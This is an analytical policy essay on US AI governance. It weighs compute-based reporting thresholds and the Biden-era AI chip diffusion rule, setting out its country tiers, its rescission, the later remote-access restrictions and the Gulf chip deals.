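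Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, made a better objection in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng* to a Senate forum. He compared judging AI by how much computing it uses to judging electric motors by horsepower. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either can go into a faulty medical device or an armed drone. Ng would regulate the device and the drone, not the motor. He suspected some large companies were exaggerating the dangers of AI to get burdensome rules that would keep out new competitors.

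The suspicion fits licensing better than this rule, which did not apply to competitors too small to spend $100 million on a training run. Ng also supported some disclosure. He wanted government agencies to be able to get information from companies with very large numbers of users, because a product with 100 million users can do more harm than a research project with 100.

The number of users is a good guide to harms such as misinformation, but a poor guide to what a few skilled attackers could do with a model. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of safety concerns. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes Mythos as one of a new class of models that find security flaws with extraordinary speed. A model like that can be dangerous before anyone has built an application with it. Ng's comparison to a motor doesn't fit this case, because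 a more powerful motor doesn't acquire new skills.

Sara Hooker, who then led the nonprofit research arm of the AI company Cohere, accepted that some models might need scrutiny but doubted that counting operations would identify them. Her July 2024 paper, as quoted by ABC News, found "no clear scientific support" for using such numbers as a proxy for risk. She also expected thresholds to fail as governments were then using them, because the relationship between computing and capability keeps changing, and a threshold that captures the most capable models one year may miss them a few years later. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, told ABC News that this was already happening because developers were getting more out of smaller models.

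Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, two researchers in AI governance, had offered a defense of thresholds that same year. They agreed that computing is a crude measure of risk, and argued that regulators should use it only as a first filter, to choose which models to examine more closely. For that job it has a great advantage, because a developer can estimate the total before training starts, when there is no model to test. Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind a 2024 bill with the same threshold, made the complementary point that 10^26 excused many models that people already knew could not cause critical harm. (Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.)

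A first filter can flag many harmless models, since later tests will clear them, but it must not miss the dangerous ones, since nobody will test those. This defense of the threshold therefore holds only as long as the most capable models stay above it.

### The frontier falls below the line

Jared Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and was the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws. The disclosure is compatible with that paper, which describes how results improve with more computing under a given method, because a better method achieves the same result with less computing.

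According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan now thinks computing is not a sufficient guide to what a model can do. Part of the reason is reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. Three successive Claude Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

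Counting that later stage doesn't fix the threshold. LessWrong user backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's totals already include it, as BIS's definition of training did. In September 2024, BIS wrote that its threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use" and expected more companies to cross it as AI advanced, but some of the advances came from models below it.

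The wording of the BIS proposal would have limited the damage. The threshold determined which companies had to report, but once a company crossed it, BIS could ask about all its "dual-use foundation models," which the proposal defined by size and dangerous abilities, with no minimum number of operations. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models having used more than 10^26 operations. One such model would have allowed BIS to ask about the company's other dual-use foundation models. A company that kept every training run below the threshold and had no giant cluster would not have had to report.

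Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's computing had usually been too high. That is an argument for mandatory reports at any threshold, because without them the government has to rely on those public estimates.

BIS expected to update the threshold. The obvious change is to lower it, but a lower threshold applies to smaller companies. A draft federal bill that circulated in 2026 set it at 10^25 operations. David Sacks, who had by then left the White House, warned that this would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley," according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) adds that he expected rich laboratories to absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. The EconoTimes article puts the leading models at about 10^27 operations,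 which may be true of the very largest but not of most Claude models.

Sacks is right that a startup could afford a $14 million training run. How much the rule would hurt that startup depends on what it requires. A few hundred hours of reporting would be a nuisance, but compulsory outside testing could be a real burden.

### The threshold after Biden

Two state laws adopted the 10^26 threshold after the order ended: California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December. Both use it to define the models they cover, so they miss the same models the order did. SB 53 also offers a way around Sacks's objection, because it reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. With a similar revenue test, a legislature could lower the compute threshold without burdening startups.

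Trump resumed monitoring AI developers in June 2026, after the hacking abilities of models such as Mythos alarmed Washington. His new executive order has no computing threshold. According to The Blaze, a conservative outlet, the Treasury Department and the National Security Agency use classified tests to decide whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model." If the developer then volunteers the model for assessment, the government gets 30 days with it before the developer shares it with anyone else.

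Testing avoids Hooker's objection, since a test measures what a model can do regardless of how much computing went into it. But officials can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so they lose the six months' warning that BIS wanted. The new arrangement also isn't obviously less of a burden for participating companies. Biden's order required them to file reports but not to delay releases, and a month is a long wait when competitors release new models every few weeks.

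## Did the diffusion rule cost the United States its partners?

A week before Trump took office, the Biden administration issued the diffusion rule, which extended its chip controls to most of the world, including many countries it regarded as friends. Nvidia, the chip industry's trade associations and later Trump's Commerce Department all said the rule would hurt American technology abroad. The department abandoned it two days before companies had to start complying, so nobody can measure how many sales or partners the United States would have lost. The argument therefore depends on what the rule allowed and on what governments did once it was gone.

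### Three groups of countries

The United States and 18 allies could buy advanced chips almost freely. Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes* lists the 18, which include Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and ten members of the European Union. Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, still could not buy the chips. All other countries were in a middle group, which according to Fortune (2025) included Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel.

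Each country in the middle group had an allocation. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) explains that the bureau would presume approval of license applications until a country used up its allocation, and would refuse them after that. A White House (2025) fact sheet put the allocation at about 50,000 advanced chips. A government could double it by signing an agreement to align its export controls, clean energy and technology security with America's.

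A company could get past its country's limit by applying to BIS for vetting. A vetted company from the middle group could buy up to 320,000 chips over two years, which did not count against its country's allocation. A vetted company from the United States or one of the 18 allies could build data centers in most of the world under a single authorization. It had to keep at least 75 percent of its controlled chips in those 19 countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any one other country. American companies also had to keep half of their chips in the United States. An American cloud company with two million chips could therefore have put 500,000 in the middle group, with at most 140,000 in the United Arab Emirates.

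In return, vetted companies had to meet American standards for cybersecurity and for guarding chips in transit. They also had to accept audits and tell BIS twice a year where they had installed their chips.

The rule also restricted exports of model weights, using the same 10^26 threshold as Biden's executive order. It covered only unpublished weights and exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one. Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could still run their own models in the middle group of countries.

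### One buyer, three orders

BIS counted total processing performance, not chips. Any buyer outside the embargoed countries could receive 26.9 million points a year without a license. An H100 scores 15,824, so this came to 1,700 H100s. A newer chip with twice the score would have used up the allowance twice as fast. For a company in Poland, three orders would have worked out like this:

| Order | Total processing performance | What the company needed |
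|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 15.8 million | No license, only a signed statement that it was within the yearly limit |
| 20,000 H100s | 316 million | A license, which BIS would presume to approve if Poland had enough of its allocation left |
| 150,000 H100s | 2.4 billion | Vetting by BIS, since the order exceeded even a doubled national allocation |

The company with the largest order might also have had to spread out its deliveries, because BIS set the limits for vetted companies in steps through the start of 2027. It could instead have rented computing power from an American company's data center in Poland.

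These quantities were substantial, since a developer with 50,000 H100s could reach 10^26 operations in about two months. But before January 2025 a Polish company needed no license for any of these orders, so for Poland the rule was a new restriction. Buyers in the UAE already needed licenses, so the rule would have made small orders easier for them.

### Smuggling, rented chips and stolen models

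Estevez told The Wire China that the roughly 175 federal agents at BIS could not stop a chip made outside the United States from going legally to one country and then illegally to another. Officials hoped the new paperwork would show them where chips were going. But the exemption for small orders left a gap, because the exporter had up to 30 days after shipping to send BIS the buyer's statement. In principle, a smuggler with ten front companies could have collected 17,000 H100s a year before BIS questioned any of the orders.

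Estevez doubts that smugglers can move enough chips to matter. "A little drip here, a little drip there," he said. He worries more about remote access, in which a Chinese company uses controlled chips over a network, for example by renting a data center in another country. This was legal. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a Washington law firm's alert, traces the gap to a 2009 BIS opinion that selling computing over a network was not an export.

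The diffusion rule left that opinion in place, but it limited how many chips an unvetted data center could obtain, and Estevez said large buyers would have to follow rules on remote access. Remote access and chip diversion can involve the same company. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Singapore-based Megaspeed provides Chinese companies with computing from data centers in Southeast Asia and is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

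Officials worried about theft of model weights for a different reason, since a thief who copies them gets the finished model without needing the chips that trained it. BIS planned to deny nearly all applications for licenses to export the weights it controlled, because it considered the risk from even one diversion "extreme." By Jared Kaplan's account, Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the control would have missed them unless BIS had lowered the threshold.

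Sullivan also wanted to keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States and allied countries. He compared it to chip and battery manufacturing, which had moved abroad and which the government was spending hundreds of billions of dollars to bring back. BIS therefore set the limits for vetted foreign companies about 12 months behind the computing clusters it expected the leading developers to use. Which countries had the largest clusters would matter a great deal if AI advanced as quickly as many leading developers expected. According to Defense One's *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies*, Sullivan told reporters that these developers expected AI to surpass people in fields from physics to electrical engineering "in the very near future."

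### Was the rule rushed?

Raimondo said the rule would keep the best AI technology from adversaries while sharing its benefits with partners. She admitted that "no rule is perfect" and expected the Trump administration to change it after reading the public's comments. She called the 120-day comment period "extraordinary" and said companies would have a full year to meet the new standards. Sullivan said agencies had worked on the rule for eight months and had considered the private sector's views throughout.

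John Neuffer, head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, said the rule lacked "any meaningful input from industry." Nvidia called it a "regulatory morass" that officials had drafted in secret and without proper legislative review. "Secret" is an exaggeration, since Fortune (2025) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied against the rule before it came out. BIS also did not need a new vote in Congress, because a 2018 law had given the executive branch power over such exports.

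But the rule's deadlines support the critics. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) made May 15, 2025 both the last day for comments and the first day companies had to comply with most of the rule. Comments could change the rule before companies had to comply only if BIS acted on them before the comment period ended. Raimondo's full year applied only to some data center security requirements.

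Officials said they could not wait, because American models were only six to 18 months ahead of China's and a delay would let China stockpile chips, as Huawei had done. Estevez added at CSIS that a new team could lose months learning how to issue a rule. The worry about stockpiling is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with a rule that gave buyers four months' notice.

### Would buyers have gone elsewhere?

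A source at Nvidia told The National, a newspaper in the UAE, that the rule would cover chips for gaming, health care and scientific research. For most individual users this is wrong. A hospital or laboratory would rarely need 1,700 H100s in a year, and Estevez said a bank, for example, could build its own server farm without a license. The complaint is stronger for a national cloud company that serves hundreds of hospitals, because all its purchases would count together.

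The administration also overstated what the exemption covered. A senior White House official told reporters that the rule would help buyers who had waited a long time for licenses, "whether that's 64 chips or, you know, 2,000 chips." A buyer of 64 chips would have avoided the delays, but a buyer of 2,000 H100s in one year would still have needed a license.

Neuffer warned more broadly that the United States would be "ceding strategic markets to our competitors." Daniel Castro of ITIF argued that the rule would alienate partners by making them choose between America and China, and would strengthen China's position. This was unlikely in the short run, because Chinese factories were struggling to make enough advanced chips for their own country in early 2025 and could hardly have supplied the middle group as well. Estevez also points out that a vetted company in a country with an American agreement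 could have bought more chips than it was likely to need soon.

The rule could more plausibly have driven partners away in the long run. Governments and companies plan data centers years ahead, and a country that expects Washington to ration its chips has a reason to welcome another supplier as soon as one appears. Nvidia also accused the administration of trying to "rig market outcomes," and the rule did favor some competitors over others. An American cloud company could get one authorization for most of the world, while a rival from Poland or the UAE could get approval only for specified locations. Some of the American companies that stood to gain still opposed the rule.

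Delays at BIS could have made this worse. An official assured reporters that the bureau had enough resources to enforce the rule. The next day, at CSIS, Estevez said he needed more agents, more licensing officers and a new computer system to replace one he joked had belonged to President McKinley. BIS would have had to track the number of chips going to every country in the middle group, so its backlog would have affected those countries.

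### Second-tier allies

Trump's Commerce Department said in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status."

The charge that the rule hurt innovation is weak as stated, since the rule did not limit chips inside the United States and the department cited no project that it would have stopped. The charge about countries' status is much stronger. Seventeen of the European Union's 27 members were in the middle group, including Poland, a NATO ally that hosts American troops, so two countries in the same single market could face different rules. Estevez himself had warned against forcing the Foreign Direct Product Rule on such allies, because negotiation might work better.

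The White House said it had chosen the 18 partly because they protected technology well. Governments in the middle group could reply that the White House had publicly told them they did not, and a larger allocation would not have fixed that.

There is little sign that the rule drove any partners away in its four months. Partners and allies protested, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But the UAE and Saudi Arabia agreed to buy huge numbers of American chips the same month Trump dropped the rule. They might have been less patient if the rule had stayed.

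### A slow repeal

Estevez told The Wire China in 2026 that he "wasn't a big fan of some of the factors in that rule," though he thought it "laid out a good methodology." He also insisted that the rule was still on the books.

He was right at the time. GAO, Congress's audit agency, confirmed in a May 12 decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), that the rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department had to submit to Congress. BIS had sent a replacement to the White House for review in February but withdrew it in March, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported.

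On November 19, 2026, a new rule formally removed most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept both an exception for companies that make and store chips and the worldwide reach of the Foreign Direct Product Rule for advanced chips.

The new rule deals with remote access more directly than Biden's did. An exporter now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of total processing performance, equal to about 760 H100s. The same limit applies to customers from other embargoed countries, and a group of linked data centers counts as one. Data centers that already provide that much have 90 days to get a license.

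BIS also added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion, and restored the earlier requirements for other countries. American companies operating in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Poland and Switzerland are on neither list. The Trump administration therefore still subjects some friendly countries to closer scrutiny, but it has singled out fewer of them and given a specific reason.

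### The Gulf deals

The UAE's preliminary agreement of May 2025 covered 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati technology company, and the rest to American companies operating data centers there.

Biden's rule would have allowed much of G42's share. At 100,000 chips a year, the company would have received 200,000 in two years, and the rule allowed a vetted company the equivalent of 320,000 H100s. But each of the Nvidia Blackwell chips that Washington later approved for G42 counts as more than two H100s, so 200,000 of them would have exceeded the limit. The American companies' share departs further from the rule. Under the 7 percent limit, companies would have needed about 5.7 million chips worldwide before they could put 400,000 in the UAE, and the agreement would add 400,000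 there every year.

In 2025, Sullivan argued that the United States should sell chips to the Gulf, require strong security there and keep most of its computing at home. Trump's Gulf deals strain the last condition most. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) describes a fear in Washington that government subsidies would lead American companies to build in the Gulf instead of the United States. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University warned that exporting so many chips with military uses could also breach America's legal duty to preserve Israel's military advantage over its neighbors. It also thought it was fair to question whether Biden's defensive approach had worked.

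Estevez is fairly relaxed about the volume. He worried about Chinese companies remotely using data centers in the Middle East, but was never very worried about smuggling through the region. He told The Wire China that he would have "no problem" with the deals if they included rules on physical security, cybersecurity and remote access.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether they do. The Commerce Department said that its approvals for G42 and the Saudi company Humain depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements," but in January 2026 the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, was still urging it to publish them. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, hopes that other countries will copy the arrangement, but they can do so only if they know the terms. Biden's conditions were burdensome, but any government or company could read them before deciding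 whether to apply. The November 2026 rule has since set a public limit on remote access from China, which applies in the Gulf and elsewhere.
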